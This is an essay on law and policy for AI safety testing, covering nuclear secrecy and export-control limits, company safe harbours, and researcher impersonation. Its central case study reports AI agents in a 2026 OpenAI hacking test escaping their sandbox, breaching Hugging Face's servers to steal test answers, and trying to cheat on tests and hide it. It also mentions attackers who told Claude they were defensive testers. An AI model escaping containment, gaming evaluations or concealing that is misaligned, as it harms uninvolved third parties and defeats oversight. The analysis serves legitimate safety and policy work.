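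In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked from public sources and interviews, but a federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the Act can constitutionally apply to information that a private person works out alone.

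An AI model could put a tester in Morland's position by combining public facts into something the government regards as secret. The tester's good purpose would not change the status of the text, but it would help against criminal charges. The Act punishes people who disclose restricted data only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or have reason to believe that the data will be used that way. A tester who tells only the developer can fairly argue that neither condition applies, but the argument is weaker if the developer's staff include foreign nationals.

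The harder problem is the practical one of grading the answers. A tester without a security clearance can run the test but usually can't tell whether a detailed answer about nuclear weapons is right, and an official who knows may not be allowed to say.

The Act is also awkward for regulators to use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists it among the "somewhat less promising" existing powers for supervising advanced models.

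### Testing inside government

Anthropic dealt with this problem by letting the government do the testing. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing the company's Claude models in a secure environment. Staff with clearances could ask the questions and judge the answers.

The two then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff without revealing secrets, and Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. The company announced in August 2025 that the classifier had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

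This is the safest legal arrangement for nuclear tests, and perhaps the only one that can check a model's answers properly. But independent researchers can't repeat the tests or see how demanding they were. The arrangement also depends on the company staying on reasonable terms with the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A judge ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public positions, and a week later a senior defence official insisted it still applied, according to *Policy Pulse*. The NNSA is part of a different department, but a developer might reasonably wonder how secure its other government partnerships are.

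Government testers also have no right to see models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give them up to 30 days of early access. In July, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs many of the US government's tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *Policy Pulse* noted that neither body had access before the model's launch.

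### Export controls on test results

Export law is the more common legal obstacle to biological and chemical tests. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that a company can break export rules by testing its own model in good faith inside the United States.

Two sets of US export rules can apply to these tests. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover information with both civilian and military uses, including some unpublished methods for producing pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technical data, including data on biological agents designed or modified as weapons. Both treat giving controlled information to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If a tester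 in Washington sends an evaluation report to a British colleague in Palo Alto, the law may treat that as an export to the United Kingdom.

Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, so the licence requirement affects ordinary tests. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish an evaluation in weeks. A developer can wait, leave out the foreign experts and get a worse test, or go ahead without a licence and take the legal risk.

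The rules exclude published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Neither exclusion suits evaluators well. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that confidential test results aren't public, and that a model trained only on public data can still combine it into something new. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* adds that a model's answer to one user isn't a publication.

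The exclusions also encourage the wrong behaviour, because an evaluator who plans to publish everything has a better claim to be doing fundamental research than one who keeps dangerous results private, which is what most biosecurity experts would advise.

Evaluators have some lawful options. Under the Commerce Department's rules, companies can share certain biological information without a licence with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules have exemptions for Australia, Britain and Canada, but they don't cover controlled information about biological agents. Both departments can issue authorisations that last several years for named people, which would suit a stable team better than a changing group of outside testers.

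A separate Commerce Department rule bars Americans anywhere in the world from providing a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not cover an evaluator who gets a model to describe such work, but they worry that researchers could be put off because the department has not confirmed it.

Just Security argues that if a foreign user gets export-controlled information from an American company's service, the company is probably the exporter. Civil liability is strict (it doesn't depend on fault), so the company could be liable even if the user jailbroke the model. Developers therefore have a legal reason, in addition to any concern about their reputation, to ban independent researchers abroad from testing whether a model will release such information.

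The Law Reform Institute, a research group, asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions about military equipment. Each model produced information that probably counted as controlled in at least one category, though the group didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

It is less clear how often export law stops an evaluation. Much of the published analysis comes from people connected with that one institute, and there seems to be no public case of an evaluator being penalised. The best evidence is OpenAI's complaint to the White House in October 2025 about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", in which it asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint is specific. The government is also willing to apply export law to AI models.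 According to Lawfare, it used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the two agencies to confirm that honest evaluations don't break the rule on assisting weapons work and to create a narrow exception for approved organisations. Those organisations would screen their staff, keep records for the government to inspect and work only with people from low-risk countries. They want to keep the controls themselves, because the threat of liability for a released model also gives companies a reason to test it first.

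### The breach of Hugging Face

Testing a model's hacking ability is legally simple as long as the test stays on the tester's own network. A company that builds a closed network can, as its owner, authorize a model to attack it. That authorization does not cover anyone else's servers.

OpenAI's test in July 2026 began in such a closed environment, with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack software. It had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to find out the most they could do. The models found an unknown flaw in software that connected the test environment to the outside, got onto the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the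 test. They then broke into its systems and took the answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contacted the police and disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's technical report, that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems.

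Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 had taken part in the hack. He described the hack as an offshoot of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on the tests and hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Other testers soon reported similar failures. Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes the Anthropic incidents as less serious and the result of human error. Meta also disclosed incidents. Agents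 attacked real internet targets during tests by a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, as well.

### Whose act was it?

An AI model can't be prosecuted. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated an AI agent as its user's tool under the CFAA. On that reasoning, OpenAI was the user of its own agents. OpenAI's position is also weaker than Perplexity's in one respect, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, while OpenAI's agents went from its test environment into Hugging Face's systems.

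Attributing the act to OpenAI doesn't make it a crime, because the Act also requires a mental state. Its main offences differ on this point:

| Offence under the CFAA | Mental state for the entry | Mental state for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Obtaining information** | Intentional access without authorisation | None |
| **Sending damaging code** | Knowingly sending the code | Intent to cause damage |
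| **Reckless damage** | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| **Other damage** | Intentional access without authorisation | None, if both damage and loss result |

Some lawyers see recklessness as the most likely basis for a charge. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that running a very capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could amount to ignoring a known risk. But the offence of reckless damage still requires the entry to be intentional, even though the damage need only be reckless. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the models to enter Hugging Face.

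Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He said he had not meant to do damage, but the appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI seems to have lacked that intention, because it meant its models to attack only inside the test.

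A prosecutor could try to get round this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which people count as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. The warning signs that Axios reports could support this argument, depending on who saw them and what they understood. The argument will be stronger against the next company whose models escape, because developers now know that it can happen.

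If a court treats the model as a tool, OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers but perhaps didn't intend to. If the court treats the model as an actor with its own aims, the model may have intended the access, but the Act can't punish a model. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent need not be malicious and may pursue its assigned goal by methods it wasn't supposed to use.

British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, even where recklessness about the damage is enough. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm by hacking.

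### Why no exemption plainly fits

OpenAI was doing defensive work in a broad sense, since it wanted to know how dangerous its models were. The existing exemptions are narrower. OpenAI could say that it had designed the test to avoid harm, as the Justice Department's charging policy requires. But it wasn't looking for flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and its agents went there to steal answers.

Belgium's rule would not suit this case either, because it requires a researcher to report within 24 hours, and OpenAI took days to establish that its models were responsible. *Policy Pulse* observed that the question of whether a tester had authorisation has no correct answer when an agent had permission to test one system and found its own way into another.

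Every exemption for hacking assumes that a person chose the target. When a model escapes its test environment, nobody has chosen the target, so the company's best protection is its lack of intent rather than its good purpose. Lack of intent may be enough to defeat a criminal charge, but it helps less against a negligence claim, which depends only on whether the company took reasonable care.

Developers have responded by strengthening containment. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. It now requires outside testers of versions with reduced safeguards to work in a hardened environment with no internet access by default. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to remove a safeguard, who approved it and what containment they relied on. Small testing groups may struggle to meet such standards, but without them, people who have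 no part in the test would bear its risk.

### The lawsuits in California

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, since the CFAA lets victims sue for their losses. It doesn't appear to have sued, and has instead worked with OpenAI on the investigation.

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

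That law rules out one defense, but the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused something else to do so. It may also have to explain why it can sue over a break-in at someone else's company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is better placed to bring a case on the public's behalf. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the breach on the company's lack of safeguards. If the court agrees that inadequate containment is itself unlawful, the ruling would matter more to evaluators than a decision about hacking law, because it would apply to any test from which a model could escape.

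### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced several bills, none of which appears to have become law by early December 2026. The first was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an order could cost a developer $20 million a day.

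The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything about the breach, so its sponsors had probably already drafted it by then. *Policy Pulse* nevertheless presented the bill as Congress's answer to the breach within 48 hours of OpenAI's admission. The events that could justify an order under the bill include a model lying to safety monitors or disobeying its operator. Evaluators sometimes provoke such behaviour on purpose, so officials would have to tell a test result from an emergency.

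The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, addresses the gap in the CFAA. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) sets out its terms. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

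The bill as reported covers what a developer "should have known" as well as what it knew. A developer therefore couldn't protect itself by never measuring what its models can do, so it has less to lose by testing. But a hacking evaluation deliberately removes some of the precautions that the bill would require. Unless strong containment counts as a reasonable precaution, the bill could punish developers for running the tests that reveal problems. The reported terms include no exception for evaluations.

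*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act to help third parties sue AI developers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, went further at the September hearing and urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He said criminal laws that depend on human intent are difficult to apply to autonomous systems.

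Strict civil liability seems fairer than stretching the criminal law, at least for large developers. It would compensate the victim without requiring a court to find an intention that nobody had, and it would give the company running a dangerous test a reason to pay for better containment. But one escape could bankrupt a university laboratory or a small nonprofit. These testers would need insurance, a cap on damages or a developer willing to cover their losses. Without one of these, they would probably leave hacking tests to the companies whose models they want to check.

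## Do offenders hide behind defender exemptions?

Some offenders pass themselves off as defenders, in three main ways. Some claim after an arrest that they were doing research. Some find a real flaw and use it to extort the system's owner. Others pose as defenders in advance to get a tool or help from an AI model. In the best-known cases that reached a court, claiming to be a defender did not prevent a conviction. But there are no reliable figures on how often offenders try this or how often it works.

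### Claiming research after an arrest

Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, built a program that searched for badly configured accounts on Amazon's cloud service. She used it to download data from more than 30 organisations, including the bank Capital One, whose breach affected more than 100 million people. She also installed software on some servers to mine cryptocurrency for herself. Capital One alerted the FBI, and Thompson had been arrested by the end of July 2019.

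Thompson's lawyers called her actions those of a "novice white-hat hacker", according to NCJA, an American criminal-justice association. White-hat hackers look for flaws so that owners can fix them. The jury heard that they use the same tools as Thompson did, Law Street Media reports. Prosecutors replied that she had never planned to tell Capital One about the flaw, and used her own messages to show that she had bragged about the intrusions.

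The jury convicted her in June 2022 of wire fraud and six computer offences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. It acquitted her of access device fraud and aggravated identity theft. About a month before the verdict, the department had published its policy against charging good-faith researchers. The policy did not cover her because she was mining cryptocurrency on other people's servers.

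Some of the facts behind the research claim did help her at sentencing. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, the judge noted that she had not made money from the stolen data and had alerted someone who could warn the bank. He sentenced her to time served, five years of supervised release and $40.7 million in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for seven years in prison.

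Anyone can claim to be a researcher after an arrest, but investigators can compare the claim with what the person wrote and did beforehand. English judges were sceptical when defendants in abuse-image cases claimed to be doing academic research.

### The Uber payment

In November 2016 Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre contacted Uber under an alias and said they had found a major vulnerability. They had used stolen credentials to download records of 57 million customers and drivers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*, they sent Uber a sample as proof and demanded money to delete the rest.

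Uber paid the two men $100,000 in bitcoin and treated the payment as a bug bounty, a reward many companies offer outsiders for reporting flaws. In return, the men signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. They also approached LinkedIn with data from more than 90,000 accounts at its subsidiary Lynda.com, and wrote that they expected "a big payment as this was hard work for us". LinkedIn tried to identify them and paid nothing. Both men pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to commit extortion.

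Uber itself described the theft as research. The label suited both sides, because the hackers got their money and Uber did not have to admit to a second large breach while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier one. An exemption that depended only on the system owner's word would therefore have been easy to abuse here.

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, helped draft the agreements and hid the breach from the FTC. A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (knowingly concealing a felony). He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*.

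Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony left to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). It held that authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether a person has permission at the moment of access, and that the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered" through a later agreement.

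The judges also reasoned that if companies could change the terms afterwards, hackers could steal data and demand retroactive permission as part of the ransom, and a company could withdraw permission from an honest researcher whose test had been lawful the day before. The ruling therefore protects researchers as well as the public, although the Ninth Circuit left open whether a bug bounty programme can authorise access in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

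### When a security professional keeps the money

Glover and Mereacre were thieves who described themselves as helpful. It is harder to classify people who have real security skills and find a real flaw, but take more than they need to prove it.

Shakeeb Ahmed was a senior security engineer at a technology company when he attacked two cryptocurrency exchanges in July 2022. He took about $9 million from one of them, then agreed to return all but $1.5 million if it did not go to the police. The other, Nirvana Finance, offered him a "bug bounty" of up to $600,000 to return the $3.6 million he had taken. He demanded $1.4 million and kept everything when they could not agree. Nirvana shut down. According to the IRS's *Former security engineer sentenced to three years in prison* (2024), he also had to forfeit about $12.3 million. As at Uber, a victim used the language of security research because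 it wanted its property back, so that language is not evidence of the intruder's motives.

The 2024 dispute between Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, and CertiK, a firm that checks the security of cryptocurrency software, is less clear. CertiK found a bug that let people start a deposit and receive the funds without completing the deposit. CertiK used the bug to withdraw nearly $3 million.

CertiK said these were tests. It said it found the bug on 5 June, made large withdrawals over the following days and reported the problem on 10 June. According to CryptoSlate's *CertiK reveals it found Kraken vulnerability and will return funds*, CertiK accused Kraken of threatening a CertiK employee on 18 June and demanding repayment without providing addresses to send it to. CertiK denied stealing anything. It said the cryptocurrency had been "minted out of thin air" and that Kraken wanted back more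 than CertiK had taken, according to The Defiant's *Certik Returns $3 Million to Kraken Amid Controversy for Holding Funds Hostage*.

Nick Percoco, Kraken's chief security officer, said the money came from Kraken's own wallets and described CertiK's behaviour as extortion. DL News reports that CertiK tried to arrange a sales call with Kraken's security team during the dispute and appeared to break almost every industry standard on bug bounties. According to The Block's *CertiK says it found Kraken's bug*, Percoco confirmed on 20 June that CertiK had returned the money, apart from a small amount lost to fees.

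Both accounts come from companies with reputations to protect, but a court could judge much of the case without deciding who was sincere. One small withdrawal would probably have proved that the bug existed, and a tester who wanted to know whether large withdrawals would set off an alarm could have asked Kraken first.

Some offenders also do legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a data thief who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the thief had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a record of accepted bug reports is weak evidence of good character.

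### Posing as a defender to get help

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified the affected organisations.

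Criminals have told the same lie to people. FIN7, a gang that stole payment-card data from American restaurants and shops, set up a fake security company called Combi Security to recruit programmers. A US judge sentenced one of its managers to 10 years in prison in 2021.

Neither group relied on a legal exemption. They had to deceive a person or a system before the attack, and a stricter statute would not have made the lie less convincing. The law matters more if tool suppliers start to treat legal status as proof of honesty, for example by giving access to anyone who claims an exemption.

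### How common is the abuse?

There seem to be no figures on what share of people who claim to be defenders are lying. Estimating it would require counting all such claims, including the true ones, and having a reliable way to tell which are false.

AI developers have some of the data. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity in the year to March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, and did not report how many of the users had posed as testers. Calculating a rate of abuse would also require a count of the honest testers who said they were testing. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September 2026 report are notable examples, not typical misuse.

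Court records have a different bias, because prosecutors publicise the cases they win and companies that pay off intruders have good reason to keep quiet. According to Courthouse News, Sullivan's lawyer said at his appeal that when Uber made the payment, nobody had ever been prosecuted after a bug bounty agreement. If so, either almost everyone who signed such an agreement was honest, or the agreements kept some offenders out of court.

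None of these defendants won an acquittal by misusing the exemptions in section 1201, the Justice Department's charging policy or a European statutory defence, but this is very weak evidence that offenders don't misuse them. The charging policy applies before a trial, so anyone who deceived prosecutors would never appear in court. The Belgian and Portuguese rules are too recent to have produced many cases. If a jury wrongly believed an intruder, the acquittal would look the same as a correct one.

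### Which safeguards stop which abuse

Laws that exempt defenders usually attach conditions meant to exclude impostors. Belgium, for example, sets deadlines for reporting a flaw, and Portugal limits payment. Each condition helps against only some kinds of abuse.

| Safeguard | False claim after an arrest | Extortion over a real flaw | Posing as a defender to get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt reporting** | Strong: an impostor has no report to show | Weak if only the victim hears of it, stronger if an authority does | None: the lie comes before the test |
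| **No demand for payment** | Weak unless the intruder asked for money | Strong | None |
| **Proportionality** | Strong: computer logs often show what the person took | Strong if they took more than proof required | Weak: it limits only what they do later |
| **Data deletion** | Some: keeping the data undermines the claim | Weak: deletion is what the extortionist is selling | None |
| **Registration** | Strong if it must come before the test | Some: the authorities know who the person is | Strong, except against people with real credentials |

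A duty to report a flaw to the victim is of limited use against extortion, because extortionists have to contact their victims anyway. Glover and Mereacre, for example, told Uber about the flaw. A duty to notify a public agency as well would have been much harder for them to meet, and would have made it harder for Uber to keep the breach secret.

A ban on demanding payment addresses extortion most directly, but it has to allow ordinary bounties. It could let people accept a reward that the owner offers while forbidding them to make silence, or the return of data, depend on being paid. Ahmed would break this rule even though Nirvana had offered him a bounty. A freelancer could still politely ask whether a company has a reward programme.

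Proportionality is probably the most useful condition for courts, because they can assess it from evidence of what a person did. It also catches people whose motives were good. The Openbaar Ministerie's *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden bij de OM-beleidsbrief Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2020), guidance from the Dutch prosecution service, describes three cases in which judges accepted that an intruder had served an important public interest and convicted them anyway:

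- One defendant used a login and password overheard at a medical centre to read patients' files. The court said that one or two files would have been enough, and that the centre should have had time to respond before a broadcaster heard about the flaw.
- Another copied a few customers' details by hand, then wrote a script that took the data of 80,000 people. The defendant told the media anonymously but did not tell the company.
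- A third got into a hospital's system, which held data on 496,064 patients, and told a trusted journalist, who the defendant knew would let the hospital fix the problem before publishing. The court accepted that choice. It convicted because the defendant logged in again afterwards and searched the records for a Dutch celebrity.

None of them seems to have used research as cover for theft. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (Openbaar Ministerie) acknowledges that ethical hackers find these limits hard to judge and often have to make several decisions quickly, and it tells prosecutors to take that into account. It also notes that a court can consider a justification only if the accused has explained their intentions, so a researcher who stays silent may be unable to rely on it.

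A promise to delete data, like the one Uber's hackers made, is weak protection because it is hard to confirm that every copy is gone. Deletion can also destroy evidence that an honest tester needs, so a better rule would let testers keep a log of what they accessed but not the data itself.

Registration is the only one of these conditions that works before any harm occurs, but it checks people's credentials, not their intentions. Pepijn van der Stap worked for a security company and volunteered for the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group that finds and reports security flaws. He was also hacking and extorting companies. A Dutch judge sentenced him to four years in prison, with one year suspended, according to Techzine.

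After his arrest, DIVD (2023) suspended him and said it had found no concrete evidence that he had misused its knowledge or resources. DIVD reported that a later investigation by the security firm Fox-IT found no sign that he had broken the group's code of conduct. He was one of more than 100 volunteers, and nothing suggests that his volunteer work gave him cover. But he would have looked like a good candidate for any register of trusted researchers.

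### What it costs to screen people

Even accurate vetting can exclude more honest people than offenders. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to use a restricted testing tool and 100 of them are malicious. If vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, it excludes 90 malicious people and 495 honest ones. The figures are invented, but few real schemes are likely to do much better.

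The vetting stops 90 offenders and admits 10. It also turns away 495 of the 9,900 honest testers, or 5%. About 85% of the people it rejects are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber offenders. The share of offenders falls from 1% of applicants to about 0.1% of those admitted.

The scheme turns away 5.5 honest testers for each offender it stops, so it is worth having if the average offender would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as the average honest tester would do good. That seems likely for a tool that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is much less obvious for one that finds common flaws in websites, especially if the rejected offenders can get a similar tool elsewhere.

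The result also depends heavily on how many applicants are malicious. If there were 1,000 of them, the same vetting would stop 900 offenders and turn away 450 honest people. If there were 10, it would stop nine and turn away about 500. Legislators who choose between strict and light vetting are therefore implicitly guessing what share of applicants are malicious.

Students and hobbyists would probably make up a large share of the honest people turned away, because they have no employer to vouch for them, and the offenders who got through would tend to have respectable jobs, as van der Stap did.

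## Can company promises and vetted access replace a legal exemption?

A company can promise not to sue people who test its AI model, and it can give chosen testers more access than the public gets. If a test affects no one but the company, the promise can remove most of the legal risk. But the promise doesn't bind anyone outside the company, and the company usually decides whom it covers. The leading developers' published policies offer little to independent testers who write jailbreaks and want to publish them.

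### What a company can and cannot promise

In a contractual safe harbour, a company authorises certain tests and gives up its right to sue over them. It may also promise not to suspend the tester's account.

The authorisation matters most because it can also affect criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorisation, so a tester who has the company's permission has a strong defence against that charge. The Ninth Circuit held in the Uber case that permission must come before the access, but left open whether a reward programme can grant it. A policy that expressly authorises testing therefore protects researchers better than a general invitation to report bugs.

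A company can also waive claims for breach of its terms of service. Researchers worry about contract law more than any other legal risk, and few legal exemptions cover it, so a company's promise can protect them from contract claims better than most statutes can.

A company's promise can't waive anyone else's rights. A prosecutor can still charge a tester whose prompt produces an illegal image, and a novelist can still sue a tester who publishes long passages of a novel that the model has memorised. The promise also doesn't cover other companies' systems, and many chatbots run on a model that somebody else developed. If a bank invites researchers to attack its chatbot, the model's developer has made them no promise and may forbid jailbreaks in its terms.

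GitHub, which hosts software code, has a partial answer to this problem. When a report affects another company, GitHub may pass on details that do not identify the researcher, but only after that company commits not to take legal action. This helps when GitHub hears about a flaw first, but not when the other company detects the test on its own.

### The proposal for two safe harbours

In March 2024, MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which proposed that AI companies make two promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts, and included model wording for both. One co-author was Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned three times.

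The legal safe harbour built on existing policies for security research and on a 2022 proposal to protect people who study social media. The company would treat good-faith research as authorised and waive its claims under anti-circumvention law and its own terms. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would confirm that the research was in good faith. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and stop if they came across other people's data.

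The second promise, which Longpre and his co-authors called a technical safe harbour, was new. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and a promise not to sue would not have protected those accounts. But a company can't easily distinguish a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's, so they suggested two ways to tell them apart. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers for access in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of that access. Alternatively, the company could let researchers appeal against a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, and restore the accounts of those who had acted in good faith.

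Advance approval would spare researchers an interruption, but it would favour people who know someone at a partner institution. Appeals would be open to anyone, though a researcher might lose access mid-study and wait weeks to get it back.

The proposal's most important condition was that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta had both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so either could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

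Tim Boucher, who studies online safety, ran into both problems. He found that a major image generator would produce nude images without the subjects' consent if users replaced forbidden words with innocent ones, such as "beach party". The company had no channel for reporting such flaws, so he published his findings. After a journalist reproduced them, the company suspended Boucher's account without giving a reason or a way to appeal, and a second journalist later found that the flaw was still there. Boucher stopped the research because he thought that opening a second account to check for a fix might violate anti-circumvention law. The Copyright Office has since concluded that it probably would not, but an appeal process would have helped him more.

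OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to some research on model safety. Few other developers seem to have followed quickly. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

Longpre and a wider group of researchers returned to the subject in March 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argued that reporting of AI flaws lagged well behind reporting of software flaws, and proposed standard report forms, disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak written for one AI model often works on others. A researcher who reports it to only one company may leave that company's competitors exposed, but reporting it to all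 of them requires several companies' permission.

### HackerOne's standard promise

The bug bounty company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the Justice Department's policy on security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI.

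A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting parts of its terms. It agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing its technical protections. It also agrees to confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else brings a case and the researcher asks for help.

The definition of good-faith research is wider than the government's in two ways. It omits the word "solely", so a tester with a second motive, such as attracting clients, is less likely to lose protection. It also covers any "unintended outcome" as well as security flaws, so it can include research into bias.

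But the researcher must use the results primarily to make the AI system, or the people who use it, safer. Suppose a lender uses a model to assess loan applications, and a researcher shows that it marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The research might not qualify, because the model's user is the lender rather than the applicants it harms. A court might read the definition generously, but the definition could easily have included everyone the system affects.

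The statement has no procedure for resolving disputes about good faith. HackerOne says in its guidance that a company should not decide the question alone or withdraw protection retroactively, and that both sides should look to common practice if they disagree. This is close to what Longpre and his co-authors wanted, but the guidance is not part of the promise.

The statement also doesn't mention account suspensions. A company that exempts research from its terms has less reason to close a researcher's account for breaking them, but software that flags dangerous prompts may suspend the account before anyone considers the exemption. HackerOne has therefore adopted most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal and little of the technical half.

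Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for traditional security research is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the AI version, and there seems to be no public list of AI developers that have joined since. Anthropic runs its reward programmes through HackerOne, but its May 2026 policy used its own, narrower wording. HackerOne's record of that policy leaves the fields for both safe harbours blank, so the blank AI field is not good evidence that Anthropic refused.

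### What the developers' own policies cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reward outsiders for finding security flaws, and all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public reward programmes.

OpenAI said in its 2024 rules that jailbreaks and similar problems don't suit a system that pays for each bug, because they aren't separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly. That is a fair reason not to pay for them, but it doesn't justify leaving researchers without legal protection. OpenAI accepted this distinction and promised a safe harbour for research on model behaviour that followed its policy, even though it would not normally pay for the results. Researchers had to keep security flaws confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

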